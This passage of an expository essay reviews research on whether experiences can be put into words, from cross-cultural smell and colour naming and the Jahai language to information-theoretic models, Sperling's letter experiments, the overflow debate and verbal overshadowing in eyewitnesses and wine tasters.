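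If the mind gave speech better access to some senses than to others, the senses should rank in much the same order in every language. The traditional order, which goes back to Aristotle, is sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell. None of the 20 languages followed it, though English came closest, and together they produced 13 different orders. In Malay, shapes had the highest average score and smells the lowest, while the reverse was true in Umpila, an Australian language. Speakers of Farsi and Lao agreed completely on what to call each taste, while Umpila speakers and users of British Sign Language struggled.

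Thirteen different orders is fewer than chance would produce, and across all the languages colour and taste tended to come first and smell last. Majid and colleagues found that the number of samples used for each sense did not explain the pattern, since 80 colours and five tastes had the same average score.

They then looked for features of each community that might predict its scores. Most of the features they examined had no reliable effect, but these did:

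| Stimuli | Communities compared | Average index |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes | Makes patterned pottery / does not | 0.51 / 0.20 |
| Angular shapes | Lives in rectangular houses / round houses | 0.35 / 0.01 |
| Sounds | Has specialist musicians / does not | 0.27 / 0.11 |
| Smells | Hunter-gatherers / others | 0.31 / 0.10 |

The last row means that two hunter-gatherers would give a smell the same name about three times in ten, and two people from elsewhere would do so about once in ten. Ten people would score close to 0.10 if three gave one name, two gave another, two gave a third, and the other three each gave a name no one else used.

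These comparisons are suggestive at best, because the sample included only one hunter-gatherer community, the Umpila, and only one community with round houses. An apparent difference between two ways of life may therefore be a difference between one community and the rest. Still, the Umpila alone are enough to refute the claim that people everywhere are worst at naming smells.

Languages with more speakers also had higher agreement overall. But Majid and colleagues counted all of a language's speakers worldwide, not just the people in the community they visited, and they suspect that this number mostly reflects industrialisation or schooling. The correlation therefore may not support Dennett's idea that talking to strangers produces a vocabulary anyone can use.

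### Smells among the Jahai

Stronger evidence about smell comes from the Jahai, hunter-gatherers in the rainforest of the Malay Peninsula. Their language has about a dozen verbs for smelling a certain way, and these do not name sources as "lemony" does. One covers petrol, smoke, bat droppings, some millipedes and the root of wild ginger. Another covers the bloody smell that the Jahai notice in squirrel blood and crushed head lice, and that attracts tigers. The verbs pick out what several odours have in common. The German smell researcher Hans Henning had declared in 1916 that nobody could do this, although anyone can pick out the white of jasmine, camphor and milk.

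*Odors are expressible in language* (Majid and Burenhult, 2014) compared ten Jahai men with ten American men of similar age in Texas. Each man named 12 odours and 80 colours. The Jahai agreed about odours as much as they did about colours, while the Americans agreed far less about odours. The Jahai used about five letters to name either an odour or a colour, while the Americans averaged 14 letters for a colour and 66 for an odour. One American, smelling cinnamon, said he couldn't get the word, and after several attempts settled on a brand of chewing gum.

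Saying that the Jahai name odours "as well as colours" makes them sound slightly better at naming odours than they are, because they agreed less about colours than the Americans did. Seven of the 12 Jahai colour words that Majid and Burenhult list are loans from Malay, and the one for brown originally meant "the colour of Milo", a chocolate drink. But the Jahai also did better than the Americans on odours, even though the test used smells such as chocolate and paint thinner, which were familiar to the Americans and not to the Jahai. It isn't obvious that the Jahai had better noses, since all ten smoked, compared with four of the Americans.

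*Olfactory language and abstraction across cultures* (Majid, Burenhult and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger experiment, in which 30 Jahai and 30 Dutch speakers, with equal numbers of men and women, described 37 odours. Each odour was a single kind of molecule, and none was clearly associated with a familiar source. The Jahai used 22 different answers in total, while the Dutch used 707. One Dutch answer was food that tastes good but stinks when it is in the pot at granny's. The Jahai began to speak after about two seconds, and the Dutch after more than 13.

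The researchers chose odours for this experiment to suit what they knew of Jahai smell words, which favoured the Jahai, while the odours in the earlier experiment favoured the Americans. The Jahai agreed more in both experiments, so the result does not depend on which odours the researchers chose.

### Practice, noses and genes

Majid (2021), in *Human Olfaction at the Intersection of Language, Culture, and Biology*, reviews the possible reasons. One is that English speakers get very little practice talking about smells. In almost 8 million words of first-person writing about the English Lake District, researchers found 28,445 descriptions of sights, 1,480 of sounds and 78 of smells. Practice seems to matter, because people name an odour more accurately if its name is a common word, such as "coffee", than if it is a rarer one, such as "cinnamon", even when the odours are equally familiar.

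The rainforest may matter too, but it is unlikely to be the explanation on its own. It is humid and full of living things, and people can't see far in it, so they learn more from smells. To separate the effects of forest and way of life, Majid and Nicole Kruspe compared two peoples who live in the same forest and speak related languages. The Semaq Beri, who hunt and gather, named odours better than the Semelai, who grow crops, which suggests that what people do with smells also matters.

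Biology is harder to exclude, because some of the Jahai advantage could come from a better sense of smell. In a study of more than 11,000 Icelanders, genetic differences in smell receptors were associated with how well people named particular odours. People who live in polluted cities also have a poorer sense of smell. Majid thinks that any genetic explanation would have to involve genes and culture changing together, and nobody has yet tested one.

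Majid also reports large smell vocabularies outside hunter-gatherer groups, in farming and herding communities and in languages with millions of speakers, including Thai. Cha'palaa, spoken in Ecuador, has 15 basic smell terms and a grammatical element that marks a word as being about smell. So the difficulty English speakers have describing smells is at least partly weak ineffability. The brain may still play a part, since smell has low scores in nearly all of the 20 languages. Levinson and Majid suggest that the senses may differ in how easily people can describe them, and that a community that cares enough about a difficult one may partly overcome the difficulty.

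### Training an adult

Churchland's proposal depends on whether adults can learn what the Jahai learn as children. Wine experts are the best-studied case. According to Majid's review, they agree with one another when they describe the smell of wine, but are no better than anyone else at describing coffee or naming everyday odours. The Jahai, by contrast, use their verbs for odours they have never smelled before. Experts learn to tell very similar things apart, such as real jasmine and an imitation, whereas the Jahai verbs group things that are quite different.

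Experts also remember wine odours better than novices do. Rosenthal's wine taster left open whether training improves only the descriptions. If it did, experts should lose their advantage when they cannot put the odours into words. But their memory for the odours is no worse when they are prevented from using language while smelling the wines. For ordinary people, by contrast, correctly naming an odour is associated with remembering it better. The experts seem to have gained something besides vocabulary, which gives Churchland some support if a concept need not be a word. It also suggests that teaching people a list of terms may not produce the same change.

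Words can help at an earlier stage, when people are learning categories. In an experiment Majid cites, people learned odour categories more easily when they heard consistent names for them. This fits the idea that the Jahai verbs teach children which smells belong together.

### Agreement and the experience itself

The Jahai agree on their names partly because they have so few. When Majid and colleagues coded the answers in the 20 languages, they kept only the main word, so "light moss green" counted as "green". A community that called every dark colour "dark" could score 1 on the index for navy, black and bottle green. The index measures how well people share a set of categories, so it can be high even when the categories are very broad.

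Words for smells must be broad. Nobody knows how many odours people can tell apart, and Majid notes that analyses of a single experiment have given figures from 5,000 to 10²⁹. Even at 5,000, a dozen verbs would each have to cover more than 400 odours on average. A Jahai speaker in Anna's kitchen might well use the verb for roasted food, and everyone else in the room might agree. But the verb would not distinguish today's coffee from yesterday's, which is the difference Anna could not put into words.

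Agreement also doesn't show whether two people have the same experience. Anna and her brother, whose colours are swapped, would score a perfect 1 on tomatoes. Majid, Burenhult and colleagues filmed their participants' faces and found that the Jahai and the Dutch, despite their different vocabularies, reacted to the odours in the same way in the first two seconds. But those expressions show mainly pleasure and disgust, and two smells can be equally disgusting without being alike.

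The Dutch answers may even have conveyed more than the Jahai ones. To a Dutch listener, "the pot at granny's" could be a better guide to a smell than a verb that fits a dozen others. Levinson and Majid suggest that people may convey things just as well indirectly, and propose testing this by having one person describe a stimulus and another pick it out. In a test with smells, a Jahai listener would hear a verb, a Dutch listener would hear a long, hesitant description, and each would try to pick the right odour from the 37. If the Dutch did as well as the Jahai, their lack of smell words would have slowed them by about eleven seconds without preventing them from reporting what they smelled.

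## Where information is lost between an experience and its report

A Dutch speaker's remark about granny's pot and a Jahai verb both give a listener some idea of a smell. Ji and colleagues use information theory to measure how much such descriptions convey. They treat an experience as one of many that the person could have had. Its richness is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify it. Its ineffability is the number still needed after the person has described it.

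Let *X* be the state somebody wants to convey and *Y* the report. The richness of *X* is its entropy,

*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of a particular state *x* and the sum runs over all the states that were possible. The unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the number of bits by which hearing *Y* reduces the listener's uncertainty about *X*. The uncertainty that remains is the ineffability:

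*H*(*X*|*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Suppose Anna is looking at one of 1,024 shades, all equally likely. It takes ten halvings to narrow 1,024 possibilities to one, so *H*(*X*) is 10 bits. Anna has eight colour names, each covering a different set of 128 shades. Hearing a name gives her brother 3 bits and leaves him with 128 candidates, so the other 7 bits are lost. If Anna also has four modifiers, such as "pale" and "deep", and each picks out a different quarter of every set, then adding a modifier gives him 2 more bits. That leaves him with 32 candidates and reduces the loss to 5 bits.

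The calculation assumes that the two of them agree exactly on where each name applies. If Anna tossed a coin between two names for every shade, while still using all eight names equally often, a name would carry only 2 bits and the loss would rise to 8 bits. Poor agreement on names therefore reduces the information a name carries, however many names there are. Majid and colleagues measured this agreement in 20 languages.

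On this account, every shade has a name that narrows it down, so none is entirely outside Anna's vocabulary. Most content loosely fits some shared concept, whereas the reporting reading of the selectivity thesis concerns content that fits none.

Entropy is a questionable measure of richness, though, because it depends on what else Anna might have seen. A plain patch of colour counts as 10 bits if it is one of 1,024, while a painting crowded with figures counts as only 1 bit if she knew it would be one of two. *The Complex Brain Hypothesis* (2026) raises a related problem about the entropy of brain activity, which can be high both in experiences that overflow with content and in experiences with almost none. It proposes that richness depends on the complexity of the model of reality the brain is using. Entropy also doesn't measure importance, since a forager who knows everything about a mushroom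 except whether it is poisonous may be missing only one bit.

### From stimulus to sentence

Ji and colleagues divide the route from the world to a report into five stages:

1. A stimulus, such as light from a painted wall, reaches the senses.
2. Specialised processes in the brain work out its colour, shape and so on.
3. Their results set off a changing sequence of activity in working memory, the small store of what a person currently has in mind. Ji and colleagues call this sequence a trajectory.
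4. The trajectory settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor.
5. The processes that control speech turn the attractor into a message.

Conscious experience depends on the trajectory, but the model leaves open whether it includes the whole trajectory or only the attractor at its end.

An attractor is like the bottom of a bowl, where a marble settles no matter where in the bowl it is released. Someone who sees the marble only at rest can tell which bowl it is in but not where it started. Perception of the Necker cube, a line drawing with two possible orientations, seems to work like this. People see one orientation or the other, never a blend, and switch between them abruptly.

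Ji and colleagues describe an artificial network that illustrates why memory might need attractors, the stable states into which a network settles. In 2013 Sussillo and Barak trained the network on three input channels, each of which occasionally carried a brief positive or negative pulse. Its task was to keep outputting the sign of the latest pulse on each channel. The three signs have eight possible combinations, and the network developed one attractor for each. It could retain a combination only by settling into an attractor, and once there it kept no information about how it had reached that state.

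The discarded detail may not matter much for a given task. In the auditory cortex of mice, Bathellier and colleagues found that small groups of neurons responded to sounds with one, two or three distinct patterns, switching abruptly between them. A computer program given only the patterns that had occurred identified the sound 86.2% of the time, compared with 87.3% when given the full record of activity.

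The argument that an attractor holds less than the trajectory is short. Let *X* now be the trajectory and *A* the attractor. The trajectory determines where it ends, so *H*(*A*|*X*) = 0. Many trajectories end in the same attractor, so *H*(*X*|*A*) is greater than zero. It follows that

*H*(*X*) = *H*(*A*) + *H*(*X*|*A*)

and so *H*(*A*) is smaller than *H*(*X*). Speech has only the attractor to work from. Processing cannot restore information that has already gone, so no message can convey more about the experience than the attractor does. Dretske thought that classifying something means discarding detail, and in this model much of the discarding happens before the speaker has chosen a word.

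In Anna's case, suppose her working memory can settle into only 64 states for colour, each covering 16 shades. That is a limit of the kind Raffman described, though the number is invented. Memory then discards 4 of the 10 bits, whatever Anna goes on to say:

| Expressions Anna can use | Bits lost in memory | Bits lost in words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 32 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 64 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
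| 1,024 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

With 64 expressions, Anna can say everything she remembers, so more names would not help her. But with only eight names, her report loses 7 bits whether or not her memory is perfect. Her brother therefore cannot tell from her report how much she forgot and how much she had no word for. He could find out by taking away the sample and asking her to pick the shade from a fan of chips. If she can't, a larger vocabulary would not have helped.

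Nobody knows how much information is lost between an experience and its report. Ji and colleagues note that a message of *n* characters carries at most 8*n* bits, whereas a brain state depends on up to 100 billion neurons. This enormous gap exaggerates how much of an experience goes unreported, because much of the neural activity may make no difference to what the person experiences.

### Why communication needs another measure

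Ji and colleagues prefer Kolmogorov complexity for communication between two people. The complexity *K*(*x*) of a state *x* is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a description of *x*. *K*(*x*|*y*) is the length of the shortest such program when it can use *y* as input.

There are two reasons to measure this loss with Kolmogorov complexity instead of entropy. Entropy is defined only once you know how probable each state is, and a listener doesn't know this about the speaker's brain. Entropy also ignores what the states are like. Suppose that whenever Alice talks about tennis, Bob thinks of Beethoven. You could then predict Alice's thoughts well from Bob's, so the conditional entropy is low, even though Bob has not understood her. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity is high, because a thought about Beethoven is little help in constructing one about tennis.

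They then prove that similarity between people puts a ceiling on ineffability. Let *s* be Anna's experience and *m* her message. Let *p* describe how probable each state is in her brain, and *q* the same for her brother's. On average,

*K*(*s*|*m*, *q*) ≤ *H*(*S*|*m*) + *K*(*p*|*q*) + *c*

where *H*(*S*|*m*) is the uncertainty that would remain even for someone who knew *p*, and *c* is a constant. The middle term is the length of the program needed to get from his brain's statistics to hers. If they are alike, it is short.

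This idea fits the common belief that people like ourselves understand us best. Ji and colleagues also apply it to Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. They think that when she first sees red, she gains something closer to an ability than a new fact, since memorising how brains respond to red doesn't make her own brain respond that way.

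But a high upper bound on ineffability doesn't show that ineffability is high. The theorem is consistent with a man born blind failing to grasp what red is like, but it doesn't imply that he must. *K* also doesn't always measure how different two experiences are. If Anna and her brother have swapped colours, the very short program "exchange red and green" converts his experiences into hers, so by this measure hers are hardly ineffable to him.

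### Sperling's letters

People may lose some of the detail of an experience before they can report it, which raises the question of whether they were ever conscious of that detail. The best-known evidence comes from Sperling (1960), *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*. Psychologists had long known that people who see a card of letters for an instant can name about four of them, yet insist that they saw more. Asking them what they saw can't settle whether they did, because they forget the letters while answering.

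Sperling solved this by testing people on a sample of what they might know, as a teacher does. Five observers looked at cards for a twentieth of a second. The hardest cards had three rows of four symbols, a mixture of consonants and digits. When observers tried to write down the whole card, they got 4.3 of the 12 symbols right on average. This limit hardly changed with the number or arrangement of the symbols. With six-letter and eight-letter cards, showing the card for half a second instead of 15 milliseconds made no systematic difference.

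In the other version, a tone sounded just as the card disappeared. A high tone meant the observer should write down the top row, a medium tone the middle row and a low tone the bottom row. Observers got about three of the four symbols right. They couldn't have known which row to prepare, so Sperling inferred that they had about three symbols available from every row, or 9.1 of the 12, which he regarded as a minimum.

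The advantage had nearly disappeared when the tone came a second late. Observers then got 38% of the row right, which corresponds to 4.6 symbols on the whole card, barely more than they could report without a tone.

Sperling also gave his results in bits, which helps locate the loss. A full card held 53.6 bits, and 40.6 of them were still available when the card disappeared. At the same number of bits per symbol, the 4.3 symbols that observers wrote down in a full report come to about 19 bits. So about 21 bits were lost between the end of the flash and the end of the report.

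### Did the observers experience all the letters?

Block argued in 2007 that observers experience all the letters in full but can get only a few into the limited store that reasoning and speech draw on. As *Methodological issues in consciousness research* sets out the argument, observers say that they saw all the letters, and the tone shows that information about every row remained after the card was gone, so the simplest explanation is that their report is true. On this view, phenomenal consciousness "overflows" access consciousness.

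According to *Visual Attention Modulates Phenomenal Consciousness*, Block calls what is actually in the store narrowly accessible and whatever could have entered it broadly accessible. Every letter was broadly accessible, but they could not all be narrowly accessible at once.

Later experiments found a store that lasts longer. In 2003 Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme showed people a ring of rectangles, then a blank screen, then a second ring in which one rectangle might have turned. People spotted the change much more often if a pointer to the relevant rectangle appeared during the blank interval than if it appeared with the second ring. The pointer helped even when it came more than a second after the first ring had gone. *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception* (Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld, 2025) describes a study in which Sligte and colleagues also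 asked people to pick the original item from four alternatives. People did better when they drew on this store than when they drew on working memory. That suggests they had kept the item itself and not just a sense that something had changed, although a blurred trace might be enough to rule out the other three.

All this shows that the information survived. Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett replied in 2011 that surviving in the brain is not the same as being conscious. They imagined a patient whose colour-processing areas work normally but no longer affect anything else in the brain. Shown a red apple, the patient sincerely says that it has no colour. A theory on which those areas are enough for experience implies that the patient is experiencing red, and no observation could count against that claim. Block can fairly reply that his letters were not cut off in this way, since observers could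 report any of them when cued by a tone. But an observer who reports a letter has access to it, so the report can't show what it was like to see the letter without access.

Ian Phillips suggested in a 2011 paper that a tone just after the flash may influence how the observer experiences the flash, because the brain takes time to produce that experience. On each trial the observer might then see one row clearly, with the tone determining which one. A 2013 study by Sergent and colleagues made this more plausible by finding that a cue given after a stimulus could lead people to experience the stimulus. The explanation fits Sperling's tone, which worked best immediately after the flash, better than it fits Landman's pointer, which still worked after more than a second.

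Others think that observers experienced most of the letters only in general outline. On this view, they saw three rows of letter-like figures but identified only a few, so "I saw all the letters" was true if it meant seeing the figures, but not if it meant seeing which letter each one was. Comay and colleagues mention that people in experiments like Sperling's fail to notice unexpected items in the places the cue doesn't point to. If they had experienced every symbol in detail, someone should have noticed these items, unless they noticed and immediately forgot.

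This view also helps Rosenthal. Brown (2014), in *Consciousness doesn't overflow cognition*, treats Block's argument as an important challenge to higher-order theories, because these theories make consciousness a kind of cognitive access. It is hard to believe that Anna had twelve separate thoughts, one for each letter, in a twentieth of a second. It is much more plausible that she had a single thought that she was seeing a grid of letters.

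In Ji and colleagues' account of Sperling's result, working memory after the tone holds the letters of one row, a summary of the grid, and an estimate of how much the summary leaves out. An attractor could include such an estimate if it encoded the size of its own basin, the set of states that lead to it. Observers would then be right to say that there had been more, even though they could not say what it was. Both sides could accept this account because it works whether or not the missing detail was conscious. For the same reason, the observers' insistence that there had been more does little to settle whether that detail was conscious.

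### Recent attempts to settle it

Comay and colleagues reasoned that if the early store is as conscious as working memory, people should be equally good at telling when their answers are right, whether they used the early store or working memory. To test this, they showed 101 people a ring of coloured letters for a quarter of a second, then asked where a particular letter had been. The question came either a quarter of a second later, while the early store was still available, or after eight seconds. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The program added a letter to the ring after each right answer and removed one after each wrong answer, which kept accuracy near 50% in both conditions.

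People could cope with more letters when the question came early, as Sperling would have expected, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right. One measure of this is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect self-knowledge. In one analysis, the late condition scored only about 0.03 higher, and people did better than chance even in the early condition. People also had eight seconds to think in the late condition, which might have improved their judgement of an equally conscious memory. Comay and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that a person might consciously see "letter-like figures" without being able to answer the question. So the result counts against the claim that the two stores are equally open to introspection, but it doesn't show that the early one is unconscious.

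Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) turned an everyday case much like Block's pneumatic drill into an experiment in *Experiencing without knowing?*. People listened to a mixture of sounds such as bells and barking, often with a faint hiss in the background, and answered questions about what they could hear. The other sounds stopped one by one. When only the hiss remained, participants had to say whether they could hear anything. Then the hiss stopped too, and they had to say whether they had noticed a change and choose which of two hisses had been playing.

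In about 12% of the trials with a hiss, people denied hearing anything and then noticed the hiss stop. Amir and colleagues analysed the 40 participants, out of 103, who did this at least four times. On those trials, they had a roughly 71% chance of choosing the right hiss. When people noticed neither the hiss nor its end, they did no better than chance. In a second experiment, people heard only the last few hundredths of a second of a hiss and chose correctly less often than the 71% in the first, so hearing a hiss stop was probably not enough to identify it.

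As with the drill, a critic can say that these people registered the hiss unconsciously and became conscious of it only when it stopped. Amir and colleagues answer that the hiss was the same on the trials where people noticed nothing, so unconscious processing should have been the same too. But the same sound doesn't guarantee the same processing, and a person who misses the end of a noise may have registered less of it from the start. The direct comparison between the two kinds of trial involved only 20 people and just reached the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.048). Amir and colleagues acknowledge that ruling out unconscious processing may be impossible.

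Work from 2026 has made the dispute more exact without settling it. *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* (2026) models a central system that receives information from specialised parts of the brain and makes it available to the rest. The model allows for differences that reach this system but have almost no effect on memory, action or speech. These would be cases of experience without access if some independent theory or measurement showed that the states were conscious. The paper also repeats Phillips and Morales's warning that an experimenter who removes every effect of a state may remove the evidence that it was conscious. Morten Overgaard still seems right that overflow is possible but the data don't demonstrate it, a view reported in *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion*.

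### Too many letters or too few words

Every symbol on Sperling's cards has a name, though participants in this debate seldom mention it. His observers could have reported any one of the symbols, and usually did when the right tone sounded. They failed to report the rest because there were too many, so capacity rather than vocabulary limited their reports. The same is true of the rectangles, which were upright or lying flat, and of the hiss, since anyone who heard it only had to answer yes.

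Different remedies work for the two limits. A well-timed cue helps Sperling's observers, who have too much to report, but another name for the letter B would not help them. Anna already knows which shade her brother is asking about, so a cue would not help her, but a new word that she can apply reliably would.

Suppose Anna sees twelve patches for an instant, each equally likely to be any of the 1,024 shades. The display holds 120 bits. If she can keep only four patches in mind and has only eight colour names, she reports 12 bits. If she could keep all twelve in mind, she would report 36. If she could keep only four but could remember and name every shade exactly, she would report 40. An experimenter who knew only that she had reported 12 of the 120 bits could not tell which limit was responsible.

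The two limits interact. Sperling used only consonants so that observers would be less likely to read the rows as words. A card with the rows FISH, BIRD and WOLF also has twelve letters, but an English reader could probably report them all, because she would have to remember only three words. A shared vocabulary can therefore increase how much fits into memory. This gives some indirect support to the selectivity thesis as a claim about efficiency, but not as a claim about what a person can report at all.

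Sperling's experiment is otherwise no evidence for the reporting reading. It shows that content can fit shared concepts perfectly and still go unreported. This doesn't refute the thesis, which holds that shared vocabulary is necessary for report, not sufficient. Nor does the experiment show that experience is ineffable, because it used letters of the alphabet, which are among the easiest things to put into words.

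The consequences for the consciousness reading are also limited. If Block is right, people can experience things they cannot access, which would count against Rosenthal's theory. But a follower of Nietzsche could still hold that people experience only what fits a common sign, because every letter fits one. If Block is wrong, the observers were conscious of a few letters and a general outline, and limited capacity kept out the rest.

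To support the consciousness reading, researchers would have to find content that stays unconscious *because* no shared concept fits it, even when memory has plenty of room. A single unnamed shade that Anna can look at in good light for as long as she likes would be a better test than twelve briefly flashed letters, because it puts almost no strain on her memory.

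## Whether putting an experience into words changes it

Suppose Anna takes as long as she likes over a cup of coffee and then does her best to describe it to her brother. Her words will leave something out. Worse, they may misdescribe her experience or change it. If she says the coffee is "a bit burnt", that could be false, because it was only bitter and "burnt" was the nearest word she had. Or searching for a word could draw her attention to a burnt note she had hardly noticed, so that the coffee smells more burnt to her once she has said so. Her report would then be accurate, but about an experience it had helped to change. Her brother couldn't tell from her words alone which of these had happened.

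Ericsson and Simon thought that the risk depends on what speakers have to do before they can speak. They distinguished three levels of verbalisation:

1. *Saying what is already in words.* Someone adding 36 and 48 in her head may be silently reciting "six and eight is fourteen, carry one". She only has to say it aloud.
2. *Recoding what is not in words.* Someone turning a shape over in her mind, or holding on to a smell, first has to find words for it.
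3. *Explaining.* Someone who has to say why she made a chess move must pick out some of her thoughts, connect them with earlier ones, and perhaps work out reasons she never considered at the time.

On their account, voicing thoughts that are already in words doesn't change the thinking, and recoding other thoughts into words only slows it down. Explaining can change it, because the speaker attends to things she would otherwise have ignored. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) later pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud made people slower but no better or worse at their tasks. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing did better than people who worked in silence.

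Chin and Schooler (2008), in *Why do words hurt?*, describe a 1993 experiment that does not fit this account. People who voiced their thoughts while solving puzzles did as well as a control group on problems that can be solved step by step, but worse on insight problems, whose solutions tend to arrive all at once. Perhaps the thinking that leads to an insight is not in words, and putting it into words does more than slow it down.

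### Reasons that nobody remembered having

Explanations can also be wrong. The best-known evidence is from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. When the experimenters asked for reasons, shoppers mentioned features such as the knit or the sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. When asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position could have mattered.

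These answers look like confabulation, a sincere-sounding account that is not based on the process it claims to describe. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people construct such accounts from theories of behaviour that they share with everyone around them. As evidence, they pointed out that people who only hear about an experiment tend to guess the same causes as people who took part. If they are right, shared concepts limit what people can report and also give them something to say when they have nothing to report. Confabulation is also a worry with programs that put a language model's internal states into English.

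But a shopper could be wrong about why she chose the last pair and right about how it felt. If she worked from left to right, the last pair may really have seemed softer because it was freshest in her mind. She couldn't have noticed the effect of position, which appears only in a comparison of many people's choices. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a good deal about their own sensations. Their evidence is about answers to "why" questions, and it doesn't show that Anna misdescribes the smell of coffee.

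When people give reasons for a judgement, they may change the judgement as well as explain it wrongly. In a 1991 study by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler, which Chin and Schooler summarise, people tasted strawberry jams. Those who listed and analysed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam agreed less with expert tasters than those who only tasted them. Looking for reasons may have changed how the jams tasted, or it may have left the taste the same but led people to give too much weight to whatever was easiest to name.

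### Having an experience and taking stock of it

In 2002 Schooler distinguished between having an experience and explicitly representing it to oneself, which he calls "meta-consciousness". He wrote that people have perceptions and feelings throughout their waking hours but only occasionally represent them in this way. The distinction covers mistakes about experience itself. Meta-consciousness can come late, as when a reader realises that she has been thinking about dinner for half a page. In one of Schooler's studies, people reading a text had to report whenever they caught their minds wandering. When the experimenters interrupted them, they still often found that the readers' minds were wandering and that the readers hadn't noticed.

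People can also get an experience wrong when they take stock of it. Any recoding can lose or distort something, which Schooler calls a *translation dissociation*. He expects this mainly when people verbalise something nonverbal, such as a face or the taste of a wine, and when an experience is faint or ambiguous. For example, some anxious people report little stress while their bodies show a lot of it. In one study, people listened to part of Stravinsky's *Rite of Spring*, and those who had to keep monitoring their enjoyment reported less happiness afterwards than those who just listened. Schooler suggests that the pleasure was too subtle to detect at any one moment, so people who kept checking concluded that they weren't enjoying themselves. But the checking may equally have reduced their enjoyment, in which case their reports were accurate.

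The philosopher Verena Gottschling objected that Schooler had not said what taking stock is. He describes it as reflecting on an experience, re-representing it and knowing that one is having it, and these are different things. Some kind of reflection may even be necessary for having an experience, since it is hard to feel pain without in some sense classifying it as painful and as one's own. Gottschling also pointed out, as Block had, that access and verbal reportability are not the same, so a missing report doesn't show that the state went unaccessed. And if an experience did go unaccessed, Schooler would need a way to tell it from an unconscious process. Gottschling suggested that the people who deny their anxiety may have several conflicting emotions and report one of them.

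Schooler replied that he had never claimed that experiences go unaccessed. People whose minds have wandered can usually say what they were thinking about, but they hadn't noted that they were thinking about it instead of reading. He was comfortable with Gottschling's suggestion that taking stock requires a third-order state, which in Rosenthal's theory is a thought about a higher-order thought. He also agreed that the theory needed finer distinctions, and suggested distinguishing between telling oneself "I was mind-wandering again" and having a continuous, wordless sense of whether one is on task, which may come in degrees.

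The reply works for mind-wandering, because the person's later report is evidence of what she was experiencing earlier. It helps less with translation dissociations, where the report itself is in doubt. To show that somebody has misdescribed an experience, a researcher needs another measure of what it was like. Recognition looks promising, because people can recognise a face they cannot describe.

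### Describing a bank robber

In 1990 Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. Everyone then tried to pick him out of a line-up of eight photographs. The people who had described the robber correctly identified him less often, by 25 percentage points in one experiment and 22 in another, even though rehearsing something usually helps people remember it. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called the effect *verbal overshadowing*.

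The samples were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 22-point difference ran from 44 points to less than one. Later studies mostly found smaller effects. Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in *Registered replication report*, therefore repeated the work in many laboratories, which used the original video and line-up and registered their plans in advance. Participants in the describing group had to write about the robber's face for a full five minutes, while the control group listed countries and capitals. By mistake, the protocol put the description before a 20-minute crossword instead of after it. The organisers learned of this before anyone had analysed the results, and decided to run the other order too:

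| Order of tasks | Laboratories | Change in correct identifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, description, crossword, line-up | 31 | −4.0 points | −7.2 to −0.9 |
| Video, crossword, description, line-up | 22 | −16.3 points | −20.5 to −12.1 |

When the description came just before the line-up, all 22 laboratories found that people who gave one did worse. When it came straight after the video, no single laboratory's result was distinguishable from zero, and a small effect appeared only when the data were combined. Overshadowing is therefore real, but it depends heavily on timing.

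However, putting the crossword first both makes people wait before they describe the robber and removes the wait between the description and the line-up. Alogna and colleagues could not say which of these changes matters. Witnesses usually describe a criminal some time after he has left, and the police usually hold the line-up some time after that. Most witnesses are therefore at risk if the harm comes from describing an older memory, but few are if it wears off within 20 minutes.

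### Wine drinkers with and without the vocabulary

Perhaps describing a face impairs memory of it because people see more in faces than they can say. Melcher and Schooler (1996), in *The Misremembrance of Wines Past*, tested this idea on 107 people. The novices drank red wine less than once a month, the intermediates drank it about seven times a month but had little or no training, and the experts were mostly wine professionals. Everyone tasted a red wine, then spent four minutes either describing it or doing a crossword. They then tasted four wines and rated, from 1 to 7, how sure they were that each was the one they had tasted before.

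In the first round, describing the wine harmed only the intermediates. Experts did about equally well whether or not they had described it, and novices did slightly better if they had, though that difference could be chance. Melcher and Schooler's explanation is that intermediates had the palate but lacked the words for what they tasted, while experts had both and novices had neither. The intermediates who did the crossword recognised the wine about as well as the experts did, but intermediates scored much lower on a short quiz about wine terms.

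Correlations within the groups fit this pattern. Among people who did the crossword, those who drank red wine more often were better at recognising the target (*r* = 0.40). Among people who wrote a description, quiz scores (*r* = 0.39) predicted recognition better than drinking frequency did. Describing the wine seems to have made people rely on what they could say about it instead of what they had tasted.

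This would help support the reporting reading of the selectivity thesis, because it suggests that the intermediates had information about the wine that they could use but not put into words. It has little bearing on Rosenthal's claim that a taster's new concepts change what her experience is like, since the experts had developed their palates and their vocabulary together. Chin and Schooler report that, to separate the two, Melcher and Schooler later had some people practise telling mushrooms apart by eye and taught others concepts for classifying them. Describing a mushroom made the first group worse at recognising it and the second group better.

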